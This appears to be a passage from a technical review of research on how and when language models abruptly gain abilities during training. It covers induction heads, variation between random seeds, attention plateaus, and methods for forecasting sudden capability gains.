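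One-layer models can't combine two heads in this way, and their in-context learning hardly improved. When the team changed the attention mechanism so that a head could match on the preceding token directly, one-layer models did improve, and larger models improved earlier than before. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

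Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence for large models, based on about 15 checkpoints. They note that some other change, such as learning to combine layers in general, could have produced both the induction heads and the improvement. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found that a sudden drop in the loss coincided with the formation of induction heads in a small artificial task.

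Induction heads seem to form at a fairly predictable point in training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that batch size and context length are enough to predict when they form in models with up to 350 million parameters. Whether they form at all depends largely on how often pairs of tokens repeat in the training text and how reliably the second token follows the first.

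### Two groups of training runs

Other capabilities vary more between seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 different seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

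If P(N) is the chance that a network of size N succeeds, the average accuracy is

$$\bar a(N)=P(N)\,a_{\text{success}}(N)+(1-P(N))\,a_{\text{failure}}(N)$$

Suppose successful networks reach 95% accuracy, the others reach 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. Average accuracy then climbs from 14% to 32%, 68% and 86%. But a researcher who trains only one network of each size will see a single jump from 5% to 95% in 74% of cases, and the size at which it occurs is partly luck. In another 23%, accuracy drops at least once as size increases. Published scaling curves usually have one run per size, so some of their jumps and reversals could arise this way.

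A network must still reach a minimum size to succeed. In a counting task, one-layer networks of every width were nearly perfect on the lengths in their training data, but none could count far beyond them. In the addition task, the first successes appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer in six-layer networks. Most runs at those sizes still failed, so a single run can greatly overstate the size a network needs.

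The two groups were still visible when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring probably did not create them.

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so the team took 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing model with half a billion parameters, and randomised the last attention layer and the output layer in each. They then trained the copies further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored close to zero on MMLU. At 10%, the copies split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring 25% or above. When the questions made up more than 20% of the mix, all the copies scored around 25% or higher. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that score when the questions made up 10%.

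Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so the split was mainly between copies that had learned to answer in the right format and copies that hadn't. Using the right format is a much narrower skill than answering correctly. The copies also formed separate groups by MMLU loss, while their training loss had a single peak.

In some tasks, the training data don't determine which rule a network should learn. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". English requires "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but the first rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?". In one setting, most of the 80 six-layer networks always applied the English rule to such sentences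 and some never did, so which rule these networks learned depended on chance.

### When fifty Pythia models learn to copy

Zhao and colleagues mainly compared finished networks. Baherwani and colleagues studied when capabilities appear during training, using Pythia models of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. They tested four tasks: copying the last number of a repeated string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and choosing "Mary" instead of "John" as the person John gives something to. They used a single prompt for each task and defined onset as the first checkpoint at which the right token was the most likely one.

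When models learned the copying task varied widely between seeds, and some of the smaller models never solved it. All 20 models with 160 or 410 million parameters did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an essay about the same experiments, describes a 410-million-parameter run in which the probability of the right number jumped from near zero to about 0.6. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the run, but a gradual rise could still happen between checkpoints without being seen.

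For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained nine further runs at each of these sizes. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the order and grouping of the training text, so the scatter could come from either source. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs also had sudden spikes in their loss and ended up noticeably worse than the rest, which may have widened the scatter at that size.

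To find out what changed at the onset, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that solved a prompt with the one before it. They recorded the attention pattern of every head in the later checkpoint, then ran the prompt through the earlier one, forcing one head at a time to use its recorded pattern and leaving the weights unchanged. They selected the 16 heads whose patterns most raised the probability of the right token. Using those 16 patterns together recovered most of the difference between the checkpoints.

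The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do most of what the task required once its attention went to the right tokens. This doesn't show that only the attention weights had changed, because a head's pattern depends on everything the earlier layers have computed. In the copying task, a pattern that points to the right number also in effect identifies the answer, so the experiment gave the model the result of a search it could not yet carry out.

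The single-prompt tests are a bigger limitation. Baherwani and colleagues found that one model can solve different prompts for the same task at different points in training. In the 410-million-parameter models, two copying prompts shared, on average, about six of their 16 most important heads. That is nearly five times the overlap expected by chance, but in one run they shared only two. The researchers suspect that a model may learn how to copy at one time and when to copy at another.

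This could explain why the ability to copy number strings appeared so late. Induction heads form early in training, and even the small Pythia models soon learned to complete a repeated word. The model may already have had the mechanism but not yet applied it to number strings.

### Plateaus in attention learning

Small artificial tasks where researchers know the best attention pattern in advance make it easier to see why attention takes so long to learn. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and write 16 more. The first output copies the first input, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, minus 17 if the sum is 17 or more. For inputs that begin 3, 5, 15, the outputs begin 3, 8, 3.

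The network soon learned to copy the first number, but its loss barely fell between steps 50 and 150. During this plateau, it tended to write the same number over and over. The share of attention on the right inputs was already rising, so the network was making progress that the loss didn't show, much as happens in parity learning.

Gopalani and Hu then found that multiplying the attention weights on the right inputs by 10 shortened the plateau, while multiplying them by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. They also froze components of a trained network and retrained the rest from scratch. There was no significant plateau when they froze the attention layer and the token embeddings. The plateau remained when they froze only the embeddings and output layer, or only the feedforward layer, which processes each token separately. This contrast is strong evidence that attention was the bottleneck in this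 task.

The evidence from language models is less direct, because Gopalani and Hu did not test whether attention caused the patterns they found. At an early checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B, the internal representations of different tokens were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.43 at step 600. Early Pythia checkpoints also had this pattern and often repeated a single token, as the small network did. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024), an earlier study, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu observed a similar plateau and drop when BERT learned to fill in missing entries of a matrix.

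The length of such a plateau can be calculated in a simplified attention layer. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, gave this layer T random tokens, each a list of d numbers, and made the target depend only on the last token. The layer has to learn both to attend to that token and how to turn it into the answer. Let a be the additional attention score of the last token, and let w measure how well the layer has learned to use it. Near the start of training,

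$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\frac{1+a}{T\sqrt d},\qquad \frac{da}{dt}\approx\frac{w}{T\sqrt d}$$

Both begin at zero. Attention is spread evenly, so the useful token has a share of only 1/T and w grows slowly. After that, w and the attention score speed up each other's growth, as two multiplied weights do. The time until the loss has fallen by a small share ε is about

$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\varepsilon\,T\sqrt d\right)$$

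Doubling the context length therefore slightly more than doubles the plateau. If the useful token appears B times in the context, the effective length is T/B and the plateau is shorter.

Zucchet and colleagues found the same tendencies in a two-layer transformer trained with Adam, but the exponents were different, with the plateau growing as $T^{0.80}$ and $d^{1.29}$. In another task that normally requires an induction head, the plateau grew as the number of token pairs in the prompt to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made it almost five times as long. They suggest that this exponent is so high because the network has to learn two attention patterns together.

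### Sparse maps and cellular automata

Baherwani and colleagues used two artificial tasks to vary how hard the right pattern is to find. In the first, a sparse linear map, the network reads 16 random bits and writes 16 more, each the parity of three input bits. The three bits differ between outputs but stay the same throughout training.

The average loss fell in several distinct drops as a one-layer transformer learned individual output bits. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two attention heads went from attending almost uniformly to focusing on the bits needed for one output. Networks with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times.

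The number of relevant bits strongly affected the difficulty. The third column of the table gives the number of possible sets of relevant bits for one output.

| Input bits | Relevant bits per output | Possible sets | Result within 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 70 | Learned |
| 16 | 3 | 560 | Learned |
| 32 | 3 | 4,960 | No progress |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | Almost no progress |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | Learned |

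The essay suggests that the network searches among possible attention patterns, so the task is harder when there are more of them. The table fits this idea, but the search need not be random. In parity learning, small differences in the gradient favour the relevant bits from the start. There is also a simpler explanation for the last row. Attention is roughly uniform at first, which is already the right pattern when every bit matters.

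The second task uses cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change together. A lookup table determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The network reads a series of rows and has to infer which of 256 tables produced them. It always needs the same small window of cells from the previous row, but longer rows make that window harder to find.

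With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. With longer rows, it stayed on a plateau before dropping, and with 512 cells per row there was no progress in 10,000 steps. The number of tables and colours mostly had little effect on the plateau's length, unless they made the task too hard to learn. Longer rows also meant fewer separate examples per training step, because the team kept the number of tokens per step constant.

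When the team raised the attention scores at the right positions, the network learned both tasks quickly. It learned the cellular automata almost immediately even with 512 cells, and the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length. It learned the linear map task with eight relevant bits in less than 1,000 steps. The remaining calculation had evidently not caused the delay.

### From one onset to a distribution of onsets

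These results are compatible with the idea that data determine when capabilities appear, since context length, repetition and the number of relevant tokens are all properties of the data and strongly affect the typical onset. But these properties don't fix the onset in a particular run. In the linear map task, all the outputs are equally common and depend on the same number of bits, so the quanta model would give them the same onset, but real networks learned them one after another, in an order that changed with the seed.

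The onset also depends on architecture for the same data. A one-layer transformer reliably learned the linear map, while transformers with eight or twelve layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps. Using more attention heads at a fixed total width helped, possibly because each head gives the model another chance to find the right pattern. MLP-Mixer, which combines tokens using learned weights for each position instead of attention, learned the map about ten times as fast as a transformer but did worse on cellular automata.

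In simple models of gradient descent, the length of the plateau depends on the starting weights, so it can differ between random seeds. This dependence is much stronger for a product of three or more weights than for a product of two. Capabilities that require several parts to develop together could therefore vary more between seeds than simpler capabilities.

Baherwani and colleagues found some direct evidence that starting weights matter in language models. They trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial sequences before ordinary text. These models tended to complete repeated words earlier than models that started from random weights, but the study used only four seeds, and the artificial sequences did not consistently improve the models' ability to continue numbered lists.

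Language models learn most individual tokens at similar points in training across random seeds. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter model five times and tracked its loss on a million tokens of test text. Learning times had an average correlation of 0.84 between runs. A token's loss curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93% of the curves for other tokens.

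Even with a correlation this high, the same token can be learned at considerably different times in different runs, because Chang and colleagues measured learning times on a logarithmic scale. If the learning times of different tokens typically vary by a factor of three around their average, a correlation of 0.84 means that the learning time of a given token typically differs between runs by almost a factor of two. A token learned at step 10,000 in one run might be learned at about step 19,000 in another, even though the overall order of learning would be much the same.

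The two kinds of study also measure different parts of learning. Most tokens in a text are common, and a model can often predict them from the previous few words. Chang and colleagues found less variation between runs for frequent tokens than for rare ones. The Pythia copying test uses one unusual prompt and requires attention to a distant token. Zhao and colleagues often tested networks on inputs unlike their training data.

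Van der Wal and colleagues found that most seeds had similar average accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Performance on grammar varies less between seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena in 96 configurations and found a median disagreement of only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Disagreement tended to be highest on phenomena where accuracy was low.

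The training data therefore plausibly determine the broad order of learning, while chance has more influence on rare capabilities that need a hard-to-find attention pattern. Researchers could check this by measuring learning times for many prompts in all ten Pythia seeds, then comparing equally frequent tokens whose cues are at different distances from them. If the difficulty of learning attention causes the variation, learning times should vary more between seeds when the cue is further away.

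## Forecasting a sudden gain before it appears

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published case of a toy model of hidden structure predicting in advance when a large language model would gain an ability. Researchers have made such forecasts by other means. They have also used signs from earlier in training to estimate when small models gain the ability to continue repeated text. A forecast can use only information available before the ability appears, so a curve fitted to a finished training run may support a theory but is not a forecast.

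### What each toy model would need

Suppose we want to know when a model will be able to name a substitute for a missing ingredient in a recipe. Each toy model requires a different measurement:

| Toy model | What sets the onset | Can we measure it in real text? |
|---|---|---|
| Quanta | Share of tokens that the skill helps to predict | Only roughly |
| Percolation | Density of links between ingredients and their uses | Yes, by counting pairs |
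| Random hierarchy | Level of the hidden rules | No, but we can measure how far apart the relevant words are |
| Product rule | Accuracy on each component task | No, this takes tests on checkpoints |

In the quanta model, a skill that helps on one token in 10 million and takes 10,000 examples to learn will appear after 100 billion tokens. If the skill is substituting ingredients, we could estimate how often it helps by counting phrases such as "instead of butter", but it may also help in recipes that never mention a substitution. To find every token it helps with, we would need a model that already has the skill. We would also have to estimate the number of examples needed from other skills of about the same difficulty.

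The links are easier to count but less useful. With 500 ingredients and 200 uses, such as thickening or sweetening, the percolation threshold is about 320 ingredient-use pairs. A modest collection of recipes would contain that many, so the formula puts the transition near the start of training. But the network trained on Lubana and colleagues' artificial language began to improve only after about 80 times as many steps as the formula implies.

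For the random hierarchy model, we can replace the unknown level with a distance in the text. If correlations fall with distance as they do in TinyStories, an ability that relies on a word 40 tokens back needs about 11 times as much data as one that relies on a word 10 tokens back. This is only a ratio, so to forecast when an ability will appear, we would also need to know how much data a comparable ability took. Cagnetta and colleagues tested the relation on average losses, not on particular skills.

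The component tasks might be to recall what the missing ingredient does, list others that do the same, and choose one that suits the dish. At 80% accuracy on each, the product rule predicts 51% on the whole task. But a model can learn to do every component task long before it combines them. The onset also varies by chance, as Baherwani and colleagues found in Pythia, so even perfect measurements might give only a range of likely onsets.

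### Early forecasts from smaller models

The first systematic attempts, in 2024, used the average loss and ignored the structure of the data. Du and colleagues found that models did better than chance on four benchmarks only once their loss fell below about 2.2. Combined with a scaling law, this threshold can be used to predict how large the next model must be. But someone has to find the threshold first, and it appeared only in the study's three longest training runs, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The team also trained 28 models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four benchmarks.

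Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to estimate the threshold from models that had not reached it. They took checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a public language model, with 3 billion parameters and trained each one further on examples of a task. This fine-tuning moved the onset to weaker checkpoints, and more examples moved it further. They described the loss E at which the onset occurs after fine-tuning on D examples as

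$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where k, α and C are constants to fit. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the predicted onset without fine-tuning.

They checked the predictions against OpenLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted onset was within 0.1 of the true one, measured in loss. By leaving out the later 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, they also measured how early the method works:

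| Benchmark | Compute at onset, relative to the models used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (examination questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical judgements) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These were not real forecasts, because the larger models already existed. Snell and colleagues made one real forecast, for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which even the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored only 0.16%. They predicted onset at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because no LLaMA 2 model is that large. The forecast is also sensitive to small errors in the loss. It put the onset at a loss only 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, so on this scaling law an error of 0.1 would change the predicted size by a factor of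 about three.

The quanta model may explain why fine-tuning brings the onset forward, because fine-tuning makes the skill far more frequent in the training data. But the model doesn't explain the formula, and Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the network or reveals an ability that is already there.

### Can the loss carry a forecast?

Both methods assume that a given loss corresponds to a given level of ability. Lourie and colleagues showed that this assumption can be fragile. They found that only 39% of tasks improved predictably, and they also compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two groups followed the same curve when the team measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at the same loss. On another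 benchmark, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which group looked better.

A threshold such as 2.2 therefore holds only for particular data. The August 2026 review *Small-Scale Experiments* accepts the 39% figure but cites evidence that loss corresponds to ability if the pretraining data stay the same, even when the architecture or the tokenizer changes. A company that kept its data the same could then forecast from its own small models.

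Other papers are less pessimistic about forecasting. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple law relates training compute directly to benchmark accuracy. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) supports such extrapolation under controlled conditions, but reports that post-training can shift performance substantially at the same pretraining compute.

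Researchers can extrapolate an accuracy curve only after some models have begun to succeed. One remedy is to measure very low success rates. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that makes the chance of solving each problem predictable from small models. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts will probably produce no successes, but 100,000 will show that the rate isn't zero. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that another method, which keeps only problems that every model solves at least once, can't forecast tasks that no model can yet do. It also warns of hindsight bias, because researchers may find a smoothly improving measure only after seeing the jump.

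### Learning curves from internal representations

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* comes closer to the toy models, because it predicts how composite tasks develop from their relation to other tasks. For each task, the researchers averaged a model's internal activity just before it answered. They then left out one of 26 composite tasks at a time and predicted its learning curve from tasks with similar activity:

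$$\hat a_c(t) = \sum_j w_j\, a_j(t)$$

Here $a_j(t)$ is the accuracy on task j at training step t, and the weights $w_j$ depend on how similar the tasks' internal activity is. The average R² (the share of the variation in accuracy over training that the predictions explain) was between 0.68 and 0.84 in nine models.

The formula can't predict a gain before it appears, because predicting a task's accuracy at step t requires the other tasks' accuracy at the same step of the same run. The researchers also recorded internal activity only on prompts that the model answered correctly, so the model must already be able to do the task whose learning curve they predict.

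The R² values also make the predictions look more precise than they are. R² here is a squared correlation, which measures whether two curves rise and fall together and ignores differences in their height. Most learning curves rise, so even a poor prediction can score well. The average error in accuracy, a more informative measure, was 7 to 20 percentage points when the researchers used all the other tasks and 19 to 32 points when they used only simple ones. In the largest OLMo-2 model, restricting the method to simple tasks raised R² from 0.84 to 0.86 while the error grew from 10 to 24 points. Much of the predictive information thus comes from the other composite tasks, which is a problem for predicting composite abilities from their parts.

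Researchers could use the weights and learning curves from a finished small model to forecast when a larger one, still in training, will learn the same tasks.

### Counting sequences in the training text

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* comes closest to forecasting from use frequency. Its method uses counts of short token sequences to estimate when Pythia models learn facts, typically to within a factor of two. For each fact, it measures how strongly the training text favours a right answer over a wrong one. After calibration on some facts, it also correctly identified whether a model acquired a lasting preference for the right answer on 79% to 85% of the others.

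The counts are available before training starts, so in principle they could be used to forecast a gain before the run begins. But these runs were already finished, and preferring one of two answers is a much simpler ability than naming a substitute for an ingredient.

The same paper reports a randomised experiment that supports one idea from the random hierarchy model. Networks learned an artificial language in which some facts were visible in short sequences, while otherwise identical facts were visible only in longer ones. Among the facts learned earliest, those that needed longer sequences took about 4.3 times as many training steps to learn. In three other types of transformer, the ratio was between 1.75 and 2.86. A forecast based on frequency alone would miss this difference.

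For induction heads, the settings of the training run seem to matter more than the frequency of the skill. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives the number of training tokens before they begin to form as

$$N \approx 570{,}000\; B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

where B is the number of sequences per training step and C is their length in tokens. Model size makes no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. With Pythia's settings, 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens. The heads had not formed in Pythia by 1.07 billion tokens and had by 2.1 billion, so the formula is somewhat early but of the right order.

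Reducing the share of passages that contained repeated pairs of tokens made the rise less steep but didn't clearly delay its start. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) measured how much repetition induction heads need by training small models on a mixture of plain text and repeated passages. Induction always appeared when repeated passages made up 35% or more of the mixture, but never at 20%, even when larger batches supplied eight times as many tokens. The quanta model's forecast would be wrong here, because in that model a lower share of useful examples only delays a skill.

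### Warning signs during training

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether the previous-token head that induction heads rely on can give early warning that they are about to form. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the seed, and each learned to continue repeated text at some point between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head's attention score passed a set threshold a median of 975 steps before this onset, which was about 15% of the training time up to that point. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

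Howe then applied the rule to new runs without changing it. A window of 300 steps contained the onset in all ten runs of a wider model with fewer repetitions, and in nine of ten runs on a new language. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and onset, so Howe switched to a ratio and predicted the onset at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. This range contained the onset in all five runs at a new learning rate. But for an alarm at step 5,500, the window runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, which is about four fifths as wide as the spread between seeds in the first experiment.

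The alarm can also go off when no sudden gain follows. Howe built a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, then made induction impossible to learn. The alarm still went off in all ten runs. Also requiring a slight improvement in copying eliminated these false alarms.

Dong applied a similar rule to public models. In five Pythia models, induction appeared at about 1.24 times the training step at which the earlier head appeared. Dong then used the same ratio to predict when induction would appear in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5%. Predicting the same onset for every model would also have worked fairly well, because induction appeared between the same two public checkpoints in all five Pythia runs that Howe examined. The exact onset times are estimates between checkpoints. Dong bases the ratio on a theory in which all the missing parts of a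 mechanism must form together, but gets its value by fitting.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect no warning at all. It calculates which attention pattern is most probable after training on a given amount of data, in a one-layer network that learns to copy the previous token. With standard attention, the most probable pattern changes abruptly at about 300 training sequences, whereas with a simplified, linear form of attention, the copying pattern develops gradually. This finding is compatible with the Pythia results, although Dong presents them as a counterexample. The paper studies the head that Howe and Dong use as their warning sign, and that head could appear without warning and still be an early sign of the induction head.

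Howe doesn't claim that the method works for the largest models. Most abilities people would want to forecast have no known precursor. Companies also train a large model only once, so they have no runs in which the ability is known to be impossible and can't measure how often an alarm would be false.
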